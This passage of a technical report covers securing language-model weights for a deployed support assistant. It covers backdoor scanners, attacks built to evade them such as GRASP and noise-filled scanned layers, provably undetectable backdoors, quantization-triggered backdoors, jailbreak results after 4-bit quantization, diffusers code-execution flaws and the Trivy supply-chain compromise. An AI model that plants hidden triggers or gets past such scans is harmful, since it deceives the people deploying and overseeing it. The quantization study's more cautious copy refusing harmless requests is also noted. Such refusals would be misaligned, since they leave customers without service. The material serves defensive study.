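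Comparing weights is also hard because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. For models trained from scratch, one team sorted the numbers in each tensor before comparing them, which raised the AUC on a set of digit-recognition models from 0.54 to 0.87. On models fine-tuned from a common starting point, sorting made detection worse, because the neurons already lined up and their positions carried useful information. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, partly to make the task harder. Teams that download a fine-tuned model and also have its base model therefore face an easier problem than many of TrojAI's tests pose.

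Trigger inversion did better in the later rounds with larger models, but it can take far more computing. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, although a newer tool, ODSCAN, cut this to a few hundred seconds. Trigger inversion is useful for a gate because it returns a candidate trigger that a reviewer can test, while weight analysis returns only a score.

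### Perfect scores on language models

In the language-model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.00. One of them, BAIT, looks for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. Poisoned training teaches the model to produce a fixed sentence, such as a piece of propaganda. Given the sentence's first word, the model assigns a high probability to each following word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, follows the most likely continuations over a set of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if one sentence stays unusually probable throughout.

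BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round on its first attempt, without tuning. Across 125 models, most trained by BAIT's developers, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. These results are the best evidence in this report that a scan can be a dependable check before deployment.

However, BAIT can detect a backdoor only if it produces a fixed answer. If a backdoor made the support assistant give slightly worse refund advice, in different words each time, BAIT would have no single sentence to recover. The round also included only models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly, or use it on thousands of customers, doesn't need one that reliable.

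A TrojAI evaluation team tested the effect of weaker triggers using models that NIST had trained but left out because their triggers worked too rarely. On 12 such language models, the four detectors with perfect scores gave very different results, and one fell to roughly chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

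A team at Indiana University gave a mathematical reason why narrow backdoors should be hard to detect. It measured the distance between what a model learns with and without the backdoor, and proved that under fairly general conditions:

```
distance ≤ (β / Z) × Pr(B)
```

Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger would work. β measures how heavily the attacker over-represents triggered inputs, and Z is a correction close to 1 when those inputs are rare. If the trigger works on one ordinary input in 1,000 and β is 10, the distance is at most about 1 percent. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by making it work in fewer situations.

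Reese and colleagues conclude that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks on language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That claim is stronger than their test results support, given the four perfect scores. But they also say that the programme's work on language models was introductory and left out agents, reasoning models and models with more than seven billion parameters. The support assistant's model has eight billion, just above the sizes the programme covered. Microsoft's scanner has since worked on larger models, but mostly in tests with a single trigger and response.

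### Triggers that nobody planted

A scanner can also find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked. Models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it. An input that exploits such a shortcut can change the model's answer just as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, which were a persistent source of false alarms.

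A high success rate doesn't reliably separate backdoored models from clean ones. In ordinary object detectors, trigger inversion could find patches that changed the answer more than half the time. For some real backdoors, the recovered trigger worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

Ex-Ray tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones in image classifiers. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes the model classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first uses clean pictures to find a small set of neurons that distinguish the two classes. Swapping these neurons' activity between a cat picture and a dog picture makes the model swap their labels. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that the patch affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably exaggerating a normal difference between cats and dogs, and Ex-Ray treats it as a natural trigger. Adding this step improved the accuracy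 of one existing scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the gate is for. Suppose adding "as agreed with your manager" makes the support assistant approve almost any refund, because its training data contained many polite agreements. Nobody has tampered with the model, so a security team would record a false alarm. But customers could exploit the phrase, so the team should fix the problem before release.

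### Removing a backdoor once a scan has found it

TrojAI's later rounds also tested repair, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. They scored each method by its fidelity, which combines how much of the backdoor it removed with how much of the model's ability it preserved:

```
fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before
         × accuracy after / accuracy before
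```

If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, it removes 80 percent of the attack's success and keeps 95 percent of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The best methods scored at least 0.94 on image classifiers. On language models, the highest score in the results that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. They call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

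Even if a scan finds a trace of a backdoor, resetting the weights it examined may not remove the backdoor. In one experiment, Khilar reset every weight the scan had examined to its original value, and the attack still worked 97 percent of the time. A team with a good earlier version should therefore reject the suspicious update and keep running the earlier version.

### Attackers who know the scanner

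In most of these tests, the attacker hadn't designed the backdoor to evade the detector being tested. Detectors do much worse when researchers design backdoors to evade them. Trigger inversion, for example, follows gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. TrojAI researchers developed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, so the gradients no longer lead a scanner to it. GRASP got past gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

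Khilar broke three successive versions of a weight scan with attacks that took little effort, settled on a fourth, and then broke that one too. One successful attack applied the poisoned training only to layers that the scan doesn't read, and filled the scanned layers with random noise of a normal size. The scan found none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. When an attacker instead trained the model to keep the scan's score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but a stronger false signal elsewhere hid it. A better scan might use that remaining evidence, although an attacker could then train against the new scan.

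### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In a 2022 cryptography paper, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, for some networks, the defender is not guaranteed to win this contest. Khilar summarises their result and two later extensions.

A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. It is computationally undetectable if no efficient program, even one given all the weights, can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. It is statistically undetectable if the weights of clean and backdoored models follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

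Goldwasser and colleagues proved computational undetectability for two kinds of two-layer network, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. The first layer of both normally consists of random numbers, which the attacker replaces with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern that acts as a key to the backdoor. Each proof assumes that a different mathematical problem is hard. One is continuous learning with errors, which involves telling ordinary random noise from noise with a hidden wave-like pattern. The other is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables. A fast solution to either problem would undermine the proof that depends on it.

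Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues later extended computational undetectability to pretrained image models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability for a class of deep feedforward networks. As Khilar describes them, neither these results nor the original one covers a large language model.

In all three, the attacker constructs the weights directly. Many real attackers could only add poisoned examples to the training data of a model that someone else trains. Kaneko argues that this difference is crucial because a backdoored model must contain something that recognises the trigger, and poisoned data can only introduce a recogniser that training can learn. This rules out recognisers that are too hard to learn, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the rest.

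This argument doesn't give us a scanner that can reconstruct a trigger from eight billion parameters with a reasonable amount of compute. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based methods recovered only about 16 percent of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. The argument also doesn't cover a hostile uploader, who can write any numbers into a safetensors file. Nobody has shown or ruled out that the undetectable constructions can work in a large language model.

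Provenance can narrow the kinds of attack the team has to consider, as well as identify the publisher. If the team can verify that a known training program produced the weights from recorded data, an attacker who controls only the data can attack only by poisoning it, and Kaneko's argument applies to poisoning. Without that history, somebody could have constructed the weights by hand.

### What an alarm or a pass is worth

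Even a scanner with good test results can give mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one update in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean updates. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, about 8 percent, are real.

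The 88 percent is the detection rate of Microsoft's scanner, but the 1 percent false positive rate is a generous assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models it was tested on. A scanner with a false positive rate p would do the same with probability (1 − p)¹³. This stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 21 percent, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. At 21 percent, only about one alarm in 240 would be real.

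These numbers matter most to a hub that scans thousands of models a day. If the support assistant's team scans four updates a year, a 1 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm every 25 years and a 21 percent rate means nearly one a year, so the team could investigate every alarm at either rate.

A pass is also informative. In the example, 12 of the 98,913 updates that pass have a backdoor, or about one in 8,200. The scan has reduced the risk to about an eighth of what it was, but how safe that leaves the team depends on the risk it started with. The starting risks in this table are invented, but the other columns follow from them:

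| What the team knows before the scan | Starting risk | Chance that an alarm is real | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix has changed and the maintainers can't explain it | 1 in 10 | 91% | 1 in 75 |
| An unknown account uploaded the model | 1 in 100 | 47% | 1 in 820 |
| An established repository published a routine update | 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 8,200 |
| A known publisher signed it and its training record checks out | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 825,000 |

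An unscanned update that is signed and has a verified training record is safer than an unknown upload that has passed a scan. A trusted reference version can help even more, because if every tensor hash matches it, the update can't have added a backdoor to the weights, and no scan is necessary.

There seems to be no reliable figure for the starting risk that a model's weights are backdoored. Researchers have counted models with malicious code, but counting those with backdoored weights would require an already trusted scanner.

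The team can make alarms more useful by checking them with a different method. Reese and colleagues suggest using fast weight analysis to select suspicious models and trigger inversion to confirm them. If the second test confirms 90 percent of the real backdoors and 5 percent of the false alarms in the example, 79 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so about 61 percent are real. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Natural trojans would weaken this assumption because their triggers work, so the second test would confirm them too.

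A clean scan also covers only the weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that an agent built on a clean model can acquire a hidden instruction after release through its stored memory, a retrieved document or a plugin. A trigger can also be the name of a connected tool or build up over several turns of a conversation, so testing the model in a chat window can't establish how it will behave in an agent. Matsuoka found no public case of the paper's full attack, in which many agents turn destructive together, although researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

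### A test that could decide between the two views

A convincing test would keep the test models hidden, as TrojAI does, but would use larger models and give the attackers the scanner's code. The testers would freeze the scanner, give independent teams several months to try to evade it, and then run it on a mix of the teams' models and clean ones. The attacks should include triggers based on meaning, triggers that work only occasionally and, to cover the case the theorems address, weights that the attackers construct directly.

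The test would need many more clean models than the 13 in Microsoft's study. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false positive rate is below 1 percent, a scanner would have to check 299 clean models without flagging any. To show at the same confidence level that it detects more than 95 percent of a given kind of backdoor, it would have to detect that kind in 59 out of 59 backdoored models. The clean models should also come from many different training set-ups, because TrojAI's detectors were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate and the length of training.

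If a scanner still caught nearly all the backdoors, teams could reasonably treat a pass as strong evidence, even for a model from an unknown uploader. If detection fell close to chance, as one TrojAI detector's did on weaker triggers, a pass would add very little to what the team already knew about the model's origin.

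## Is the model that was checked the model that runs?

A scan, a signature check or a regression test examines one set of files at one moment. The result applies to the support assistant only if its server later loads those same files. All four views of where to place trust assume that it does.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model's signature straight after download and again just before the server loads the files from disk into memory. Some engineers think one check before release is enough, because the team puts the checked model in a registry and servers load models only from there. They argue that checking again would slow down every start and give servers one more way to fail.

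The support assistant's model can change at several points between approval and its first answer to a customer:

| Step | How the model can change | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The build fetches the files again after the scan, and main has moved | A pinned commit and a manifest |
| Preparation | The team merges an adapter, quantizes the weights or converts the format | New tests on the finished file |
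| Storage | Someone with write access replaces the approved file | A signature check at load |
| Deployment | A start-up option replaces the chat template | A manifest that includes the server's settings |
| The server's disk | A copy stops partway, or a disk error alters a file | Hashing at load and at intervals afterwards |
| Memory | A hardware error changes a weight after loading | Error-correcting memory and repeated test prompts |

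### The gap in Hugging Face's diffusers library

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for running image, video and audio generators. Like the transformers library, it is supposed to block a model's custom Python code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, describe several ways to bypass this block in *FaceHugger*, published on 27 July.

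In one of the flaws, diffusers downloaded a model's configuration file, checked it for references to custom code, and then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. Without a pinned commit, each request fetched the latest commit on main. If the repository changed between the two requests, the second could bring in unchecked code, which diffusers ran without a warning.

The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an advisory in the public software-flaw database OSV, gives about 0.5 seconds. An attacker could hardly time a change to hit one chosen victim, but a popular repository has many downloads a day. If somebody swapped its files once a minute, a swap would fall within the 0.3-second gap for about one new download in 200.

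The flaws have three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws:

| Identifier | Severity (out of 10) | What went wrong | Does a pinned local copy prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The files could change between the check and the download | Yes |
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check overlooked a code file that the loader would run | Not if the approved copy contains the file |
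| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | Some ways of loading a model skipped the check or applied it to the wrong repository | No |

Pinning a commit hash closes the timing gap because both requests then return the same files. Having the files already in the local cache also closes it. The simplest approach is to download once by commit hash, compare the files with the manifest and load from that folder, so that nothing upstream can affect the load.

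However, two of the three variants of CVE-2026-44513 affected models in a local folder. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that diffusers ran the trust check inside its download function, which it didn't call for local files. In one variant, diffusers ran custom component code from the folder even when the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. A team could therefore have pinned and verified a repository and still run hostile code that was in it from the start. A download limited to weights, configuration and templates would have left out the Python files containing that code. OSV advises people who can't upgrade to search local folders for unexpected `.py` files.

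Version 0.38.0 fixes all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code, wherever that code comes from. Every earlier version is vulnerable. Hugging Face released the fix on 30 April, so teams that updated promptly were already safe when the full account appeared. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no known attacks using the timing flaw as of 27 November.

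The support assistant doesn't use diffusers, but Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in transformers that affects users who have already allowed custom code. In some cases, transformers reads the configuration from one commit and fetches the Python file from a newer one. It prints a warning but runs the file anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and pinning `code_revision` avoids it.

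### Changes the team makes after the scan

Suppose the support team merges an adapter trained on its own conversations into the approved model, then quantizes the result to about 4.5 bits per weight. The file shrinks from 16 to 4.5 gigabytes, and the model runs on a cheaper GPU. The hashes of the changed tensors no longer match the manifest, and nobody has tested the new file.

Quantization can change which requests a model refuses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 percent of the time before quantization and 34.8 percent after. The quantized copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was more cautious in general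 and no better at recognising harm. A support team using such a copy might see it refuse more ordinary customers.

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The model continued into harmful content 18.0 percent of the time before quantization and 24.2 percent after, as scored by an automated judge. The increase was 19 percentage points by Kaya's own labels, although the 95 percent interval runs from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

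Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, changed the refusal rate by close to zero on average. Applying half the real error to Llama lowered its compliance by 5.8 points, a little over half the full effect. The exact pattern of rounding therefore matters, and it differs between quantization tools. A common 4-bit format from llama.cpp had no such effect on Llama or Qwen2.5. A team can't rely on somebody else's test of "the 4-bit version" unless that test used the same file.

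Comparing single answers is a poor way to test a quantized copy, because even 8-bit quantization, which had no measurable effect on the overall rate, changed the judge's verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the test with supplied openings. The team should run the same prompts through the original and the copy, and count the disagreements in each direction. For Llama, the original alone complied on 54 prompts, and the 4-bit copy alone complied on 13. If quantization had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about one in two million.

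*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass its tests at full precision and behave harmfully only after quantization. The team deploying the model therefore has to run its behaviour tests on the final file it will serve. It should also test again after merging an adapter, because *Watch your steps* (2025) describes hidden behaviour that later fine-tuning can activate.

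Weight inspection works better before these steps, because rounding to 4 bits usually moves the weights much further than an ordinary fine-tune does and can hide the change the team wants to examine. The pipeline can inspect the original weights and the adapter first, then convert them and test the result.

Format conversion can also introduce errors in the tokenizer or chat template, even if it preserves every weight. An attacker who can edit the start-up command can use llama.cpp's `--chat-template-file` option to load a different template without changing the model. The deployment manifest should therefore include the template the server uses, the start-up command and the version of the inference engine.

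The team should convert the approved weights itself, using a pinned version of the conversion tool. If the tool always produces the same output from the same input, a second machine can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. CoSAI recommends a new signature for every derived model, including quantized ones, and describes chains of signatures that link each model to the one it came from. An investigator who finds a problem in the 4-bit file can then trace it back to the adapter or the upstream weights.

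### When the scanner itself is compromised

An attacker can also compromise the tools that do the checking. Many build pipelines run Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, attackers published a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also changed the version tags of two GitHub Actions (ready-made pipeline steps) to point to malicious code. They changed 76 of the 77 tags for the Action that runs Trivy and all seven for the one that installs it. Pipelines that used one of those tags to request an old, trusted version then ran the attackers' code.

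Microsoft (2026) observed that the malicious code on infected build machines collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets, sent them to the attackers, deleted its temporary files and then started the real Trivy scan. The scan finished with the expected output, so the pipeline's operators had no reason to suspect anything.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) connects the attack to an earlier break-in. After disclosing that break-in on 1 March, the maintainers replaced their credentials but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The attackers could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones.

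Five days later, the campaign reached LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* says that LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest version of Trivy on every run, with no pinning or checksum. According to JFrog, the attackers stole credentials from the pipeline and used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the developers believe the compromise came from Trivy. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's official Docker image pins its dependencies, and customers who ran it weren't affected.

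A model scanner needs the same precautions as the model. The team should pin its scanners and GitHub Actions to full commit hashes, check the hash of any program that an Action downloads, and wait a few days before adopting a new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious Trivy release, which the maintainers removed the day it appeared, and the two malicious LiteLLM releases. It wouldn't have helped with the moved tags, because they carried old version numbers. Waiting also means using slightly older detection rules, which seems acceptable for a nightly job.

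Restricting the scan job also limits what a compromised scanner could steal. The job can run on a fresh machine with read access to the quarantine folder but no passwords or internet connection, since a static scan of downloaded files normally needs neither. A separate job, which runs no outside scanner, then reads the report and signs the approved model.

Write access to the model store needs similar care. If an intruder steals a build credential that can replace the approved weights and also edit the manifest or sign models, they can make the replacement look approved, and a check at load will pass. The team should keep the signing key away from the jobs that build and upload models, give servers read-only access, and configure the store to reject overwrites, so that an intruder has to break into at least two systems.

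### Verifying the model when the server loads it

At start-up, the server verifies the manifest's signature, hashes the files on its disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that verification of a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model fails after `config.json` is deleted, even though the weights are intact.

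The start-up check can also enforce a policy. CoSAI suggests checking who signed the model before checking its files, and adding rules such as a ban on pickle. It also describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as a benchmark score. The team could sign its regression results together with the hash of the file it tested, and have servers reject any file whose hash has no passing result. This would stop a colleague from deploying the 4-bit model after testing only the full-precision one.

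The cost depends mainly on the machine. In a benchmark by Sigstore, verifying a 14-gigabyte model took 1.8 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors and about two minutes on one with two. For the support assistant's original 16 gigabytes, this works out as:

```
large machine:  16 / 14 × 1.8 s  ≈ 2.1 s
small machine:  16 / 14 × 123 s  ≈ 141 s
```

The 4.5-gigabyte version would take about 0.6 seconds on the large machine and 40 seconds on the small one. These are rough estimates from an old benchmark that Sigstore ran only once. The small machine had 4 gigabytes of memory, so reading from disk may have taken much of the time. A loader that hashes the file while loading it avoids reading it twice.

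A few seconds of hashing matters little for a server that restarts once a week. It matters more for a service that starts extra servers whenever traffic rises, but the team can keep verified servers ready or hash with more processors. Hashing time is therefore a weak reason to stop at one gate. The team doesn't need to repeat slow checks, such as a backdoor scan or a regression suite, on a file whose hash hasn't changed.

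If the server hashes a file, closes it and lets another program reopen it, somebody with write access could replace the file in between, which would reintroduce the diffusers problem. Llama.cpp normally maps the model file into memory and reads parts of it as needed, so an edit on disk can affect a running server. Storing the files where the serving process and other jobs can't write to them prevents both problems.

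Teams that run their servers in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can add an admission controller. It checks each request to start a container and rejects any that break the team's rules, such as a request to use an image without the right signature. In 2025, Red Hat listed automatic model verification by admission controllers as a future use of model signing. But an admission controller that checks only the image doesn't check weights the container downloads after it starts, so the server has to verify those itself.

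### Corruption on disk and in memory

Weights can change without an attacker. An interrupted copy may leave a file incomplete, and a failing disk may return wrong data. Some errors are far more serious than others. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can fill later calculations with infinities and NaNs. Flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.504, a change customers probably wouldn't notice.

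CoSAI advises verifying the files just before loading them, which would catch either error on disk. A server may then run for months, so a scheduled job should hash the files again, perhaps once a day. These checks can reveal a failing disk or an intruder's edit before the next restart loads the changed files.

A hash of the file can't detect an error that occurs after the weights reach the GPU. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, so the team should leave it switched on. The team can also run logprob tracking on its own server every hour, using the results from just after a verified start as the reference. If the results shift when nobody has deployed anything, the team can restart the server to load a fresh copy of the weights. If the shift returns after the restart, the cause is more likely to be the hardware or the software.

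### Returning to a known version

A server shouldn't load a model that fails verification. Servers already running the last approved version can keep serving customers, and new servers can load that version from a backup. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises teams to back up model weights as rigorously as databases.

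The backup should include the tokenizer, template, settings and engine version as well as the weights, because nobody has tested the old weights with a new tokenizer. It should be stored where the normal build credentials can't change it. Practising the switch to it every few months will show whether the old version still starts.

An intruder who can change which version the servers load could roll them back to an old model with a known flaw, because that model still has a valid signature. The team should keep a separate signed list of the versions that servers may load and remove a version as soon as somebody finds a serious problem with it. Servers need to check the list's date as well as its signature, or the intruder could restore an old copy of the list.
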